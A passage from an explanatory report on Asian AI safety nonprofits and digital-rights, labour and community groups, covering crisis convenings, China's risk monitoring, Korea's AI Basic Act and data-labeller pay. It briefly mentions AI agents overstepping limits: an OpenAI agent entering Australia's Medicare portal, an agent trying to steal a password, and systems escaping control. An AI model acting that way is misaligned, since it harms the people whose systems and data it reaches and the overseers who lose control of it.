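3. Send them a private memo of two to four pages within ten working days.
4. Hold two or three closed calls with interested governments or institutions.
5. Turn the discussion into pilots or working groups, each with a named leader.

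AISA would consider the project a success if governments or institutions were actively helping to design three or four concrete proposals and a senior decision-maker had confirmed support for at least one. It would then coordinate the work or hand it to someone better placed to do so. Few nonprofits publish such clear criteria for judging whether they have failed, and AISA deserves credit for doing so.

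The session took place on 17 February 2026. In a press release two weeks later, AI Safety Asia (2026) named five speakers: Russell, Lee, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, the Japanese policy expert Yuko Harayama, and Azizjon Azimi, who chairs Tajikistan's AI council. They discussed three kinds of crisis. In one, a deepfake damages relations between two countries before anyone can show it is false. In another, a cyberattack that uses AI spreads from country to country. In the last, an autonomous system operates in one country, runs on computers in a second and causes trouble in a third.

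The last is the least familiar and the best argument for the session. A Thai electricity company might use an AI system hosted in Johor that cuts power to a town across the border in Laos. The Thai engineers could see the commands the system gave, and the data-centre operator in Johor could see whether the machines were working normally. Officials in Vientiane could see only that the power was out, and they would need to know within minutes whether the cause was a fault or an attack. Each country would have part of the answer, but its officials may not know whom to call in the other two.

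According to AISA's account, the discussion focused on this sort of problem. Governments know how to run a joint response because they already cooperate on pandemics and cybersecurity, but the people who evaluate AI systems lack direct channels to each other. Joint testing helps create those channels, since officials who have run a test together are more likely to call each other when something looks wrong. AISA also compared AI with aviation, nuclear energy and medicines, where regulators set an acceptable level of risk and make companies show that they meet it. The comparison is sound for a government with power over the developer, but it is less useful to the government of Laos, which has little such power.

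The public results fall well short of the plan:

| What AISA planned | What it has made public |
|---|---|
| A ministerial-level session | The session, though none of the five named speakers was a serving minister |
| Two or three follow-up calls | No announcement |
| A memo to participants | Nothing, since the memo was private |
| Three or four proposals designed with governments | No announcement |
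| Senior support for at least one proposal | No announcement |

This doesn't prove that the project failed. The press release came out around the time the memo was due, so it was too early to report on the calls. Governments may also have asked AISA not to publicise the work. But nine months is long enough for at least one pilot to become visible, and AISA does not appear to have announced one. The most likely explanation is that the officials had a good discussion and then returned to other work.

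It is also unclear how much of the $60,000 AISA raised. It had hoped to support a reception for the second International AI Safety Report as well if it raised about $100,000. The reception took place on 18 February at the Canadian High Commission, with Yoshua Bengio as the main guest, but this doesn't show that AISA raised the larger sum, because Canada was already providing the venue and basic logistics.

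In October, Singapore proposed its international pilot for reporting AI incidents. The pilot resembles what AISA wanted, and Lee works for a Singaporean agency. But the resemblance is weak evidence of AISA's influence, because Singapore had been testing models with other governments for years and had its own reasons for the proposal.

AISA could still rescue something useful from the project with a much smaller goal. Five governments could each name a technical contact who answers the phone at night, then practise the Laos scenario twice a year. AISA could publish how many countries took part and how long the calls took, without revealing anything sensitive.

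### Concordia AI in Beijing

Concordia AI depends much more on good relations with one government. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025) describes it as a social enterprise. Tse, its founder and chief executive, is a former investment banker and is affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain. Concordia studies Chinese policy, measures the risks of models and brings Chinese and foreign experts together.

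The conditions it works under explain much of its method. ChinaTalk's October 2026 article *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety work in China has almost no funding. Chinese charities received about US$21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and most of the Chinese money went to established causes such as health and education. China's charity law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A separate 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits that had received 80–90% of their money from abroad later got about the same share from within China.

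The article also estimates that Western donors spend US$250–600 million a year on AI safety. Even if some wanted to fund independent work in China, they would have few legal ways to do so. State-backed institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory therefore do most of the research, and they also develop models. Concordia has worked with that laboratory on a framework that sorts dangerous abilities into green, yellow and red zones, with red meaning that developers should suspend work.

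Concordia's most distinctive product, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks of cyberattack, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls it the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Developers test their own models in different ways and choose which results to publish, so a single outside comparison is useful even if its scores are rough.

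In May this year, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported the platform's findings that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise could come from more capable models, weaker safeguards or a change in the tests, and only the first two would mean that the danger had grown.

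Concordia also publishes an annual survey of AI safety in China. The 2025 edition found that Chinese institutions had gone from publishing 11 papers a month on frontier safety to 26 within a year, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. But only three of 13 leading developers had published specific results of safety tests, and none had published results on chemical or biological weapons or on loss of control.

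SemiAnalysis, an American firm, later reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It checked 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released up to September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run more tests in private. The agreement between the two counts suggests that Concordia does not simply flatter Chinese industry.

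Concordia AI also sometimes criticises official plans, though mildly. When China announced its global action plan on AI in 2025, Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that the plan's implementation was unclear and that details of the proposed cooperation organisation were vague. Much of this work appears in English, so it probably does as much to explain China to foreigners as to put pressure on Beijing. That is valuable because Western officials may not realise that some people in China worry about losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a state-affiliated think tank that accepted the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

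The main criticism of working this close to the state concerns what the state means by "safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Concordia's platform avoids the problem by measuring dangers that the Chinese and US governments both recognise. This allows it to publish in China, but its results don't show whether a chatbot hides political facts from its users.

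Concordia has access to senior figures in AI and government. Its own forum at the 2026 Shanghai conference drew the UN's technology envoy, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Bengio. Its latest policy briefing, published on 29 October, covers China's new export controls for AI.

### FAR.AI and other groups

FAR.AI tries to influence governments by giving them test results. Founded in 2022, it opened its Singapore office, its first outside the United States, on 30 July 2026. According to its staff profile *Edward Yee*, its red team has improved the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and informed governments in Europe.

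In Singapore, FAR.AI is working with IMDA to measure how persuasive chatbots are and what this could mean for vulnerable users. One way to do this is to ask people how strongly they believe something, let them talk to a chatbot that argues against it, and ask again. A second group should discuss something else with the chatbot, because people's answers also change when nobody has tried to persuade them. The announcement gave no date for results. FAR.AI's main earlier output in Singapore was a discussion paper on securing AI agents, which it produced with the country's cybersecurity agency in 2025.

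A finding from this work would reach an agency that can use it, which AISA can't promise for a memo. The drawback is that FAR.AI also works closely with OpenAI and other developers and, like government institutes, needs their goodwill for some of its access.

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, openly engages in political advocacy. Before the 2025 federal election it coordinated a public letter asking for a national AI safety institute and a binding AI law. The government announced an institute that November but dropped its plans for a general law. At the Seoul summit, Australia had already promised to create an institute, so the campaign may have helped hold ministers to that promise rather than given them the idea.

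Gradient Institute, a research charity, works more quietly with officials and companies. Its *2025 Impact Report* says the institute shaped Australia's national AI guidance and helped hundreds of organisations use AI responsibly. These are the institute's own claims, and the guidance is voluntary. A group that helps a minister's department write guidance has more to lose than an advocate does by calling for a law that embarrasses the minister.

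Japan's AI Alignment Network focuses on researchers. Its seminars connect Japanese scientists with people abroad who study alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. One of the network's research fellows reviewed AISA's 2025 study. Any results from the network's work will be papers and research careers, and a government may not notice them for ten years.

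Smaller groups do similar work in cities where few people yet study the subject. AI Safety Hong Kong reports on Manifund that its monthly reading groups draw 20 to 25 people and its webinars up to about 200 registrations. It has also responded to a Hong Kong government consultation on a five-year plan. In Singapore, Miro Plueckebaum, the founder of the Singapore AI Safety Hub, argued in a September article in The Business Times that the world can pace AI development and asked how Singapore could help.

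### The charge of an imported agenda

Critics of these groups can point out that most of their intellectual framework, and probably much of their money, comes from a community centred on San Francisco, London and Oxford. AI Safety Hong Kong's team includes the managing director of Effective Altruism Hong Kong. Three of the four speakers at AISA's first roundtable, on Indonesia, were also AISA advisers, and two of those three came from Oxford and a European safety network. Nearly 70% of participants in AISA's roundtables then favoured putting resources into societal risks.

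AISA also describes AI risk differently to different audiences. In the Brookings study, it presents catastrophic risk as something that can wait briefly while countries get the basics right. For the Paris Peace Forum, it wrote of urgent preparation for "exponentially accelerating" risks. Charities often adjust their message to their audience, and the two statements don't quite contradict each other, but a Cambodian official who had read only the first might be surprised by the second.

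The objection is stronger in China, where ChinaTalk notes that some people see talk of AI doom as Western paranoia or a plan to hold the country back. American export controls make this suspicion easy to understand. In Delhi, the more common complaint was about access. Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation, risks* reports that Amitabh Kant, a former Indian government official, called AI not "fit for purpose" if women, farmers and students don't use it. He was arguing for fairness and did not attack the safety groups, but a ministry that shares his view will put any additional money into access first.

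The groups reply that the failures of frontier AI will not stay in the countries that build it. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records Russell making this point at another session in Delhi. At the same session, Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, discussed how countries can act on AI safety without controlling where frontier models come from. The evidence for Russell's point has grown since. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and Australia had neither built the agent nor set the rules for training it.

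Foreign funding is also a poor test of whose agenda a group serves. *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026) describes a three-year project by the Sri Lankan research organisation LIRNEasia and three partners to study AI policy across South and Southeast Asia, with an emphasis on rights, inclusion and local needs. Canada's development research agency and the British foreign ministry support the project. If foreign funding discredits AISA, it discredits this project too, yet hardly anyone would call privacy or fair work foreign concerns in Sri Lanka because a Canadian agency funds research on them.

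The origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is right. A pathogen designed with an AI system would be as dangerous in Manila as in Boston. Origin matters more when organisations choose what to work on first. A donor in California who cares about extinction would rather pay for a workshop on AGI than for a scam hotline in Dili, even if both are good ideas, and a small nonprofit will tend to do the work that donors will fund.

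The second half of the reply, that local expertise is the remedy, is only partly right. Trained officials in the region can notice failures that a foreign laboratory would miss, respond faster and negotiate better, but they can't stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model. In the worst scenarios, which interest these groups most, local expertise mainly gives a country more warning and improves its diplomacy. Those benefits are still worth having, but AISA tends to promise more.

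A fair test of a project is whether it would still be useful if fears of catastrophe proved exaggerated. FAR.AI's work on persuasion passes easily, because a chatbot that can persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings is harmful even if no catastrophe follows. A tested list of emergency contacts also passes. The value of an observatory that tracks progress towards AGI depends much more on the fears being right, and ASEAN could get most of that information for free from the International AI Safety Report.

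AISA could answer much of the criticism by publishing a list of its donors and letting the officials it trains choose the scenarios they practise. Officials in Timor-Leste would probably start with an online scam. A good exercise could begin with that scam and then have them consider what would change if the scammer were an AI agent that nobody could switch off.

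## Digital-rights, labour and community groups

AISA works mostly with officials, whereas digital-rights groups, unions and community organisations are more likely to criticise them. These groups usually come to AI through an older problem, such as police surveillance or unpaid wages. They use "safety" to mean protection for the people subjected to a system, and "sovereignty" to mean that people control their own data and have a say in the technology used on them. A government that wants sovereignty for itself can be the main obstacle to people having that control.

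### The affected person in South Korea

In 1990 a South Korean soldier, Yoon Seok-yang, revealed files on floppy disks showing that military intelligence was spying on civilians. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview with Chang Yeo-kyeong of the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, describes the resulting lawsuit as the country's first over the privacy of personal information. In 1998 the Supreme Court recognised citizens' rights over their data. Activists founded the Korean Progressive Network Center, known as Jinbonet, that year and campaigned for the data protection law of 2011.

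Chang's main idea about AI is the "affected person". Suppose a company in Busan buys software that sorts job applications. The software's developer and seller have duties under the AI Basic Act, but the Busan company is only a "user" and has none. The applicant it rejects isn't even a user. Chang considers the exemption for hospitals and companies that use AI the Act's biggest flaw, as 김, in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*, reports. (The Act does define affected persons and says in general terms that they should be able to get an explanation.)

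She proposes rights at three levels. The first would let people find out whether a developer has trained AI on their data, and opt out. The second would entitle them to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, which requires companies to keep documents and regulators to have the power to investigate. The third covers long-term effects in fields such as medicine, and is the hardest to turn into law because it is unclear whom a patient would sue if doctors slowly lost the ability to diagnose without software.

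### What the Korean groups asked for and got

Jinbonet (2025) objected that the Act banned no uses of AI, covered too few high-impact ones, had weak penalties and remedies, and exempted defence and national security. In April 2025 civil-society groups asked the science ministry for a wider scope, more safeguards, and a role for people they had recommended in drafting the enforcement decree, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). When the draft decree appeared in November, civil-society critics called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would damage competitiveness (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

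The groups then had help from inside the state. In December the National Human Rights Commission made eight demands about the draft, and 15 organisations backed all of them in a *Korea CSO Joint Statement*. The signatories included two unions, a lawyers' committee and a consumer association. Comparing the demands with Shin & Kim's summary of the final rules and with what the ministry did next gives a poor score:

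| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Define high-impact fields precisely and include emotion recognition at work and school | In January the ministry thought no Korean service was high-impact |
| Protect job applicants, patients and borrowers | The duties still centre on "users" |
| Narrow the exemption for defence and national security | The exemption remained |
| Lower the frontier threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations | Refused |
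| Keep records for ten years | Refused, and the period stayed at five |
| Strengthen human-rights impact assessments | Optional, though assessed products get priority from government buyers |
| Remove extra exceptions to investigations | The ministry suspended nearly all investigations for at least a year |
| Put human-rights experts on the national AI committee and let them help write guidelines | A separate advisory group later got a civil-society division |

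The demand for a lower threshold is surprising, because safety nonprofits usually care more about training computation than rights groups do. A model trained on as much text as Qwen3 would reach the lower threshold with about 46 billion parameters, compared with 460 billion for the higher one. The 15 organisations pointed out that no system in South Korea had reached the higher threshold. A duty set at that level would therefore cover no existing system there and protect nobody, whichever risk it was meant to address.

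The groups were more successful on two other points. In April 2025, members of parliament proposed suspending the Act's duties on companies for three years. MLex (2025) reports that the Human Rights Commission urged parliament to be careful. The duties took effect on time in January 2026, but companies got at least a year without fines, so this was perhaps a partial success.

Civil-society groups also gained a part in discussions on reforming the Act. In late March 2026 the ministry set up a 50-member group for this, with divisions for scholars, industry and civil society. This was almost a year after the civil-society groups had asked to help draft the decree, which was already in force by then. A smaller group that includes the divisions' leaders began drafting in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). Where the divisions disagree sharply, the officials running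 it may write two versions of an article, which would at least put the civil-society version before the people who decide.

The amended Act also provides for "AI-vulnerable groups" to take part in policymaking, and a draft decree added job seekers, farmers and women returning to work, among others, to these groups, as Shin & Kim explains. The term refers to people who have trouble using AI, so a job seeker counts as vulnerable if she can't afford a good chatbot, but the change gives her no claim against a company whose software rejected her.

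Members of parliament have since taken up the groups' concerns. One bill would add non-discrimination standards to the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections*. Another, from September, would let people demand an explanation or review of an AI decision, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026). The same parliament has hundreds of AI bills, so these two are weak evidence that a law will follow.

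### Personal data without consent

The clearest defeat for these groups came in August 2026, with an amendment to South Korean law. Companies could normally reuse personal data without consent only after pseudonymising it, which means replacing names and other identifiers. The amendment lets them develop AI with the original data if pseudonymised or anonymous data is inadequate, safeguards are in place, the purpose serves the public interest or protects people's interests, and the privacy regulator approves.

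A coalition formed in March, known in English as AI Civil Action, demanded that parliament start again, arguing that the bill broke the rule against using data for a new purpose and left victims with almost no remedy. Kim Hee-soon of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a large watchdog group, objected that the regulator could skip the review for similar cases, according to The Kyunghyang Shinmun's *내 정보, 동의도 없이 AI에 제공* (2026). The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions feared that employers' data about workers would later affect working conditions and jobs. Newspim's *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다* (2026) reports that parliament passed the amendment on 20 August.

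The government's argument has merit, because a developer who wants to detect strokes from changes in speech needs recordings of patients, and a voice can identify a person even without a name attached. Altering the recordings to hide who is speaking could also remove the signs of a stroke. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) presents the change as a lawful basis for work in the public interest. But the same example shows why the coalition objected, since a hospital could ask patients for permission but may not have to under the amendment.

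The speed of lawmaking was part of the problem. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that AI Civil Action learned of a special law on data centres only after it had passed the committee stage. Parliament's environment committee had no part in the review, and the bill passed within days. A coalition of 17 groups had more warning about the national AI action plan and sent the government a 41-page response, according to its press notice of January 2026, but the comment period lasted less than three weeks, over New Year.

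### Facial recognition in India

Indian groups have used the courts and freedom-of-information requests. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group in New Delhi, asked the Delhi police how they used facial recognition. In 2022 the police replied that they treated a similarity score of 80% or more as a positive match. The score is the software's estimate of how alike two images are, not an accuracy rate. A lower cut-off flags more wanted people but also more innocent ones.

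Even a good facial recognition system makes many mistakes when it scans a crowd. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. The software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people. It will produce about 109 matches, and only nine of them (8%) will be correct. Police can check each match before acting, but an officer who trusts the software may stop all 109 people.

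S. Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, says police stopped him in May 2021, told him to remove his face mask and photographed him. With the foundation's support, he asked the Telangana High Court to declare the state's use of facial recognition unlawful, partly because no law specifically authorised it. In January 2022, the court asked the state to respond. It doesn't appear to have given a final ruling, and police forces have since bought more systems.

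India's 2025 governance guidelines would do little for Masood because they rely on existing laws, including a 2023 data protection law that lets the central government exempt its own agencies. The government's emphasis on access doesn't address his complaint either, since he wanted less contact with this AI system.

### A Southeast Asian network and the power to block

In August 2019, during protests in Papua, the Indonesian government slowed mobile internet access there and then cut it off. The Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet), based in Indonesia, and the Alliance of Independent Journalists sued the president and the communications minister. In June 2020 a Jakarta administrative court ruled that the restrictions had been unlawful.

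The ruling came about nine months after access had returned, too late to restore anyone's connection. In 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected a separate challenge to the blocking power. Indonesia could therefore still block services, as it did with Grok in January 2026.

This makes blocking a harder question for rights groups than for ministers. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake wants the tool blocked immediately, while a journalist in Papua has good reason to fear an official who can block a service within a day. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each order with reasons and have it expire after perhaps 14 days unless a judge renews it. That would have allowed the Grok ban and made the Papua shutdown much harder to continue.

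Regional networks help groups learn from cases like this one. EngageMedia, a nonprofit that grew out of video activism, published a study of AI governance in Southeast Asia in 2021, more than two years before ASEAN's guide. In 2023 it brought together digital-rights groups from across the Asia-Pacific in Chiang Mai. There is little sign that either the study or the meeting changed the text of ASEAN's guide.

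### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, serves five iwi (tribes) and holds decades of recordings of native speakers, many of whom have died. Its staff wanted software to transcribe the archive because few people can still understand the older speakers well enough to do it by hand.

Te Mana Raraunga, a network founded in the mid-2010s, had already argued for Māori data sovereignty, meaning Māori authority over data from or about Māori people, language and resources. Te Hiku turned this into a way of working:

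1. **Consent.** The station explained the project to Māori communities before it collected anything new.
2. **Collection.** In 2018 about 2,500 people read more than 200,000 phrases aloud through a website, which gave Te Hiku over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days.
3. **Storage.** Te Hiku kept the recordings under its own control instead of putting them in a public collection that any company could copy.
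4. **Training.** It built speech recognition from them. A later version transcribed Māori with about 92% accuracy.
5. **Access.** Outsiders must ask before they use the data. They have to respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and return any benefits to Māori.

The last step is the basis of Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from and decides each request, whereas an ordinary open licence gives everybody permission in advance. For example, Te Hiku might let a Māori language school use a transcription tool for free but would refuse a company that wanted to sell the recordings. Te Hiku turned down Lionbridge, an American company that was looking for Māori speech data.

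The licence binds only people who ask to use the archive. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model, released in 2022, on audio from the internet that included more than 1,000 hours of Māori, over three times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly, but a licence on their own archive gave them no power over recordings elsewhere on the web. By 2022 no outside organisation had used the licence, and nobody had tested it in court.

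Te Hiku also depends on Nvidia's chips and software, so it has sovereignty over its data but not over the rest of the AI stack. It can't speak for every Māori person either. Some would probably prefer the big companies' products to work well in Māori as soon as possible, even if nobody asked permission. The best answer to them is that Te Hiku asked permission and still produced a working tool.

New Zealand's government helped pay for this work and left Te Hiku in control of the data. South Korea, by contrast, will require anyone who builds AI training data with government project money to share it through a national platform from April 2027. The platform held 945 datasets at the end of 2025. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) lists exceptions for trade secrets, privacy, copyright and national security, but the organisation running the project decides whether one applies. If a Korean group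 like Te Hiku took the money, its speakers' wishes alone might not be enough to keep the recordings off the platform.

### Data labellers and call-centre workers in the Philippines

People who label data for AI have less control than Te Hiku's volunteers. These workers mark objects in images, sort text or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers use the results to train models. In August 2023 The Washington Post reported that at least 10,000 Filipinos did such work on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. The Post interviewed 36 current and former workers, and 34 said the company had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments.

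One labeller in the Philippines spent four hours on a task that should have earned her US$2 but received 30 cents, less than eight cents an hour. The minimum wage there was then about $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region, but platforms treat labellers as freelancers, who don't get it. Labellers can't easily strike either, because platforms can send their tasks to workers in another country.

Outsourcing employees have more bargaining power because they share offices and employers. BIEN, a network of Philippine call-centre and other outsourcing workers, campaigns for secure jobs, better pay and the right to organise. AI matters to its members because software can already monitor their calls and could later replace them. By early 2026 the campaign had brought mostly publicity, since the general AI bills were still stalled in Congress.

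A useful law could require companies to give notice before they replace a team with AI, and require platforms to pay workers for completed tasks within a fixed time. The payment rule would be easier to enforce if it also covered the companies that buy the labelled data. Otherwise a platform could close its Manila operation without paying its workers, who would then have to claim the money from a company abroad.

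Even strong unions have trouble when a government sees AI as a race. Hyundai Motor Group announced in early 2026 that it would put Atlas humanoid robots in its factories. Chang says that when workers raised concerns, President Lee Jae-myung publicly criticised their union. Yi (2026) reports in *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash* that the government was also considering looser labour rules for its chip and AI megaprojects, and that unions feared the exception would become normal. One of the nine bills that 안 listed covers AI that assigns work, but it would protect Hyundai workers more against algorithmic management than against being replaced by robots.

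### Agreement and conflict with safety nonprofits

Rights groups and safety nonprofits both distrust companies that evaluate their own work. Chang objects that the science ministry and its agencies review human-rights assessments internally, without involving the Human Rights Commission. This objection resembles safety researchers' concern about developers testing their own models. An independent tester could check a hiring model for discrimination and an AI agent for attempts to escape its limits, though few people are qualified to do both.

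Digital-rights groups and AI safety advocates also agree on liability. In June 2025 five South Korean organisations asked the new government to address AI safety and unemployment and to guarantee compensation procedures for harm, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025). Compensation helps victims, and the prospect of paying it makes developers more careful before release. In an article for the APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, Jinbonet linked its campaign to scientists elsewhere who want "safe and trustworthy AI". The two movements are closer than one would expect from arguments about "present" and "future" harms.

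The agreement starts to break down over incident reporting. Singapore's proposed pilot would let governments exchange reports securely, which works well for incidents such as an AI agent trying to steal a password. It works much less well for Masood, because the government would be both the subject of the report and the body that files it. Rights groups need affected people to be able to file reports themselves, and at least a summary to be public.

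Safety researchers and rights groups differ in the same way over national security. Many safety researchers accept that a developer may give a dangerous model to trusted governments first, so that they can repair their defences. A rights group will ask what else those governments might do with it. The 15 Korean organisations wanted tighter limits on the security exemption because military and intelligence uses can threaten the right to life. They seem right even if catastrophe is the main concern, since an AI system that escapes control in an army is at least as dangerous as one that escapes control in a bank.

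These groups and AI safety nonprofits disagree most about what to do first. Data labellers who haven't been paid will care more about their wages than about a workshop on superintelligence, and a safety nonprofit may see a wage dispute as outside its remit. This disagreement probably matters little when both want the same law, such as compulsory testing, and more when they compete for the limited time a ministry gives to outsiders.

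National language models cause less disagreement among these groups than between rights groups and governments. Okolo and Raji describe dependence on Western AI as a contemporary form of technological colonialism, which is a good argument for building a model in a country's own languages. But a ministry that collects a minority's speech without asking treats that minority in much the same way. If Cambodia's planned Khmer model is later extended to Bunong, a language of the north-east, the developers could agree with Bunong speakers before recording on who may use the data and who can withdraw it. Agreeing afterwards would be too late, because one village's stories are hard to remove from a trained model.

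## What limits civil-society influence and how to measure it

To negotiate over a project before it starts, a community needs an organisation that can operate legally, pay its staff and find out about the project in time. Many groups in the region struggle with at least one of these. Even when a group gets a hearing, it is hard to tell whether the group changed anything.

### Foreign funding and foreign influence

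India has some of the region's most demanding rules on foreign donations. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, a nonprofit needs registration or project-specific permission to take money from abroad. The Caravan's *Guilt by Association* reports that nearly 22,000 organisations have lost their licences under Narendra Modi's government, and that the losses most affected rights-based work, minority-run organisations and prominent critics of the government.

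India tightened its rules on foreign funding for nonprofits again in June 2026. According to The Tribune's *Centre tightens FCRA rules, NGOs must specify purpose of funding* (2026), a nonprofit must now state where in India it will work and which of five purposes the money is for (religious, social, economic, cultural or educational). Its leaders must disclose their social media accounts, and a group whose chief office-bearers are foreigners will not normally qualify. To keep its registration, a group must also have spent at least ₹1 million (about US$11,000) of foreign money over two years, which could be difficult for volunteer groups with irregular income.

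A bill before parliament would go further. Under the bill, an authority appointed by the government would take over anything a group had bought with foreign money if its registration lapsed, according to Outlook Business' *Is India Tightening The Rules Around Foreign Capital?* For example, a group in Hyderabad might use an American grant to buy computers for testing police facial recognition. If its certificate expired before the home ministry approved the renewal, the authority could take the computers and eventually sell them. The group would therefore depend on the government it investigates to approve its renewal on time.

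The bill's stated aim is to stop foreign money from harming the national interest, public order or security (Narayan, 2026, *A Renewed Push for Stringent Funding Restrictions on NGOs*). That aim is legitimate, but it doesn't require the state to take a group's equipment over a late renewal. Parliament may take up the bill in the session that starts on 21 December.

Courts provide some protection. The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative lost its registration but won permission to spend ₹2 million of its reserves on running costs. In September the Delhi High Court dismissed the government's challenge to that order, according to The New Indian Express's *FCRA cancellation only bars foreign funds* (2026). The sum, a little over US$20,000, won't keep an organisation going for long.

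Singapore's law focuses on groups with political aims. Since December 2023, the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act has let officials designate an organisation as "politically significant". The organisation must then disclose large political donations and foreign ties, and officials can restrict its foreign donations. Under an earlier law, the government listed the human-rights group MARUAH as a political association in 2010, which stopped it from taking foreign money. There is no sign that Singapore has designated an AI group, and one of its agencies works openly with the American group FAR.AI. But a local group that moved from testing chatbots to campaigning for an AI law would have to consider the risk of being designated.

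### Speech and association

In 2016 the Singaporean activist Jolovan Wham organised an indoor forum on civil disobedience at which Joshua Wong, a campaigner from Hong Kong, spoke by video link. The forum needed a police permit because Wong was a foreigner. Wham didn't have one, and a court convicted him in 2019. Singapore hosts many AI conferences with foreign speakers, so the permit rule probably does little to limit technical discussion. The rule is more of a problem for a group that wants a Korean campaigner to explain how to oppose a data law.

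Amnesty International closed both its Hong Kong offices in 2021, saying that the national security law made it impossible to work without fear of serious reprisals. Groups that saw this have good reason to prefer quiet meetings with officials to public criticism.

India's new framework also bars anyone who produces news and current affairs from receiving foreign contributions, Outlook Business reports. A nonprofit that publishes investigations into police AI would need legal advice on whether the ban covers its work.

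### Closed consultations, short deadlines and English

In February 2025 MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government agency, looked for consultants to study the feasibility of ASEAN AI SAFE, the regional safety network. Its *Request for Information (RFI)* required bidders to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the terms of reference, then gave them a week to submit a plan. The agency asked for experience with governments, companies and academia but didn't mention civil society.

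Confidentiality is common in tenders. The consultants also had to map stakeholders and run four workshops, so they may have invited some nonprofits. But an outside group could not easily find out what the study would cover, and MyDIGITAL does not appear to have published the results.

An open consultation can also be too short to be useful, as South Korean groups found when they had less than three weeks over New Year to respond to the national AI action plan. In other cases, officials may not respond to submissions. The New Indian Express' *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session* (2026) reports that the Indian parliamentary committee examining the foreign-funding bill had held only four sittings between September and mid-November. DNA's *NGO-ट्रस्ट पर कसेगा शिकंजा, क्या है FCRA अमेंडमेंट बिल?* (2026) reports that an opposition member, P. Wilson, listed 12 submissions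 and complained that groups had received neither an acknowledgement nor a hearing. The committee did hear from Christian and Hindu organisations, accountants and law teachers.

Language limits who can take part in regional policy. ASEAN's charter makes English the bloc's working language, so a Cambodian union that wants to comment on a draft needs someone who can read it and write a legal argument in English. This favours think tanks in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, whose staff may know little about the union's members.

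### Dependence on overseas donors

Many groups depend on short grants from abroad. AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026* shows that its appeal for a crisis session in Delhi reached its full goal of US$100,000. The appeal was due to close four days before the session. Getting several governments to change how they handle a crisis could take years, but the grant covered only the events in Delhi and a short follow-up.

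Donors can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to the work. USAID, the American aid agency, helped develop ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap, but Chua and colleagues warned in 2025 that cuts at the agency had made future digital projects uncertain. Membership fees would be steadier, but few people will pay to join a group that studies AI policy.

### Industry money

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, helps pay for training, research and meetings with policymakers through the ASEAN Foundation's AI Ready ASEAN programme. The programme has trained over 100,000 learners and supported more than 3,000 trainers, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). In Manila in February 2026, the foundation presented two studies it had developed with ASEAN's senior digital officials, who also review ASEAN's AI texts. Most unions and rights groups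 probably never work that closely with these officials.

One of the studies found that students, teachers and parents in ten countries were adopting AI faster than they were learning to understand it. In Vietnam, almost 90% of students used generative AI, but only about a quarter had formal training. Google.org's regional head said the findings supported investment in AI literacy. Training suits Google because it creates more users and puts no new duties on the company. The finding is still plausible, and the research also pointed to fraud, data breaches and the need for stronger governance.

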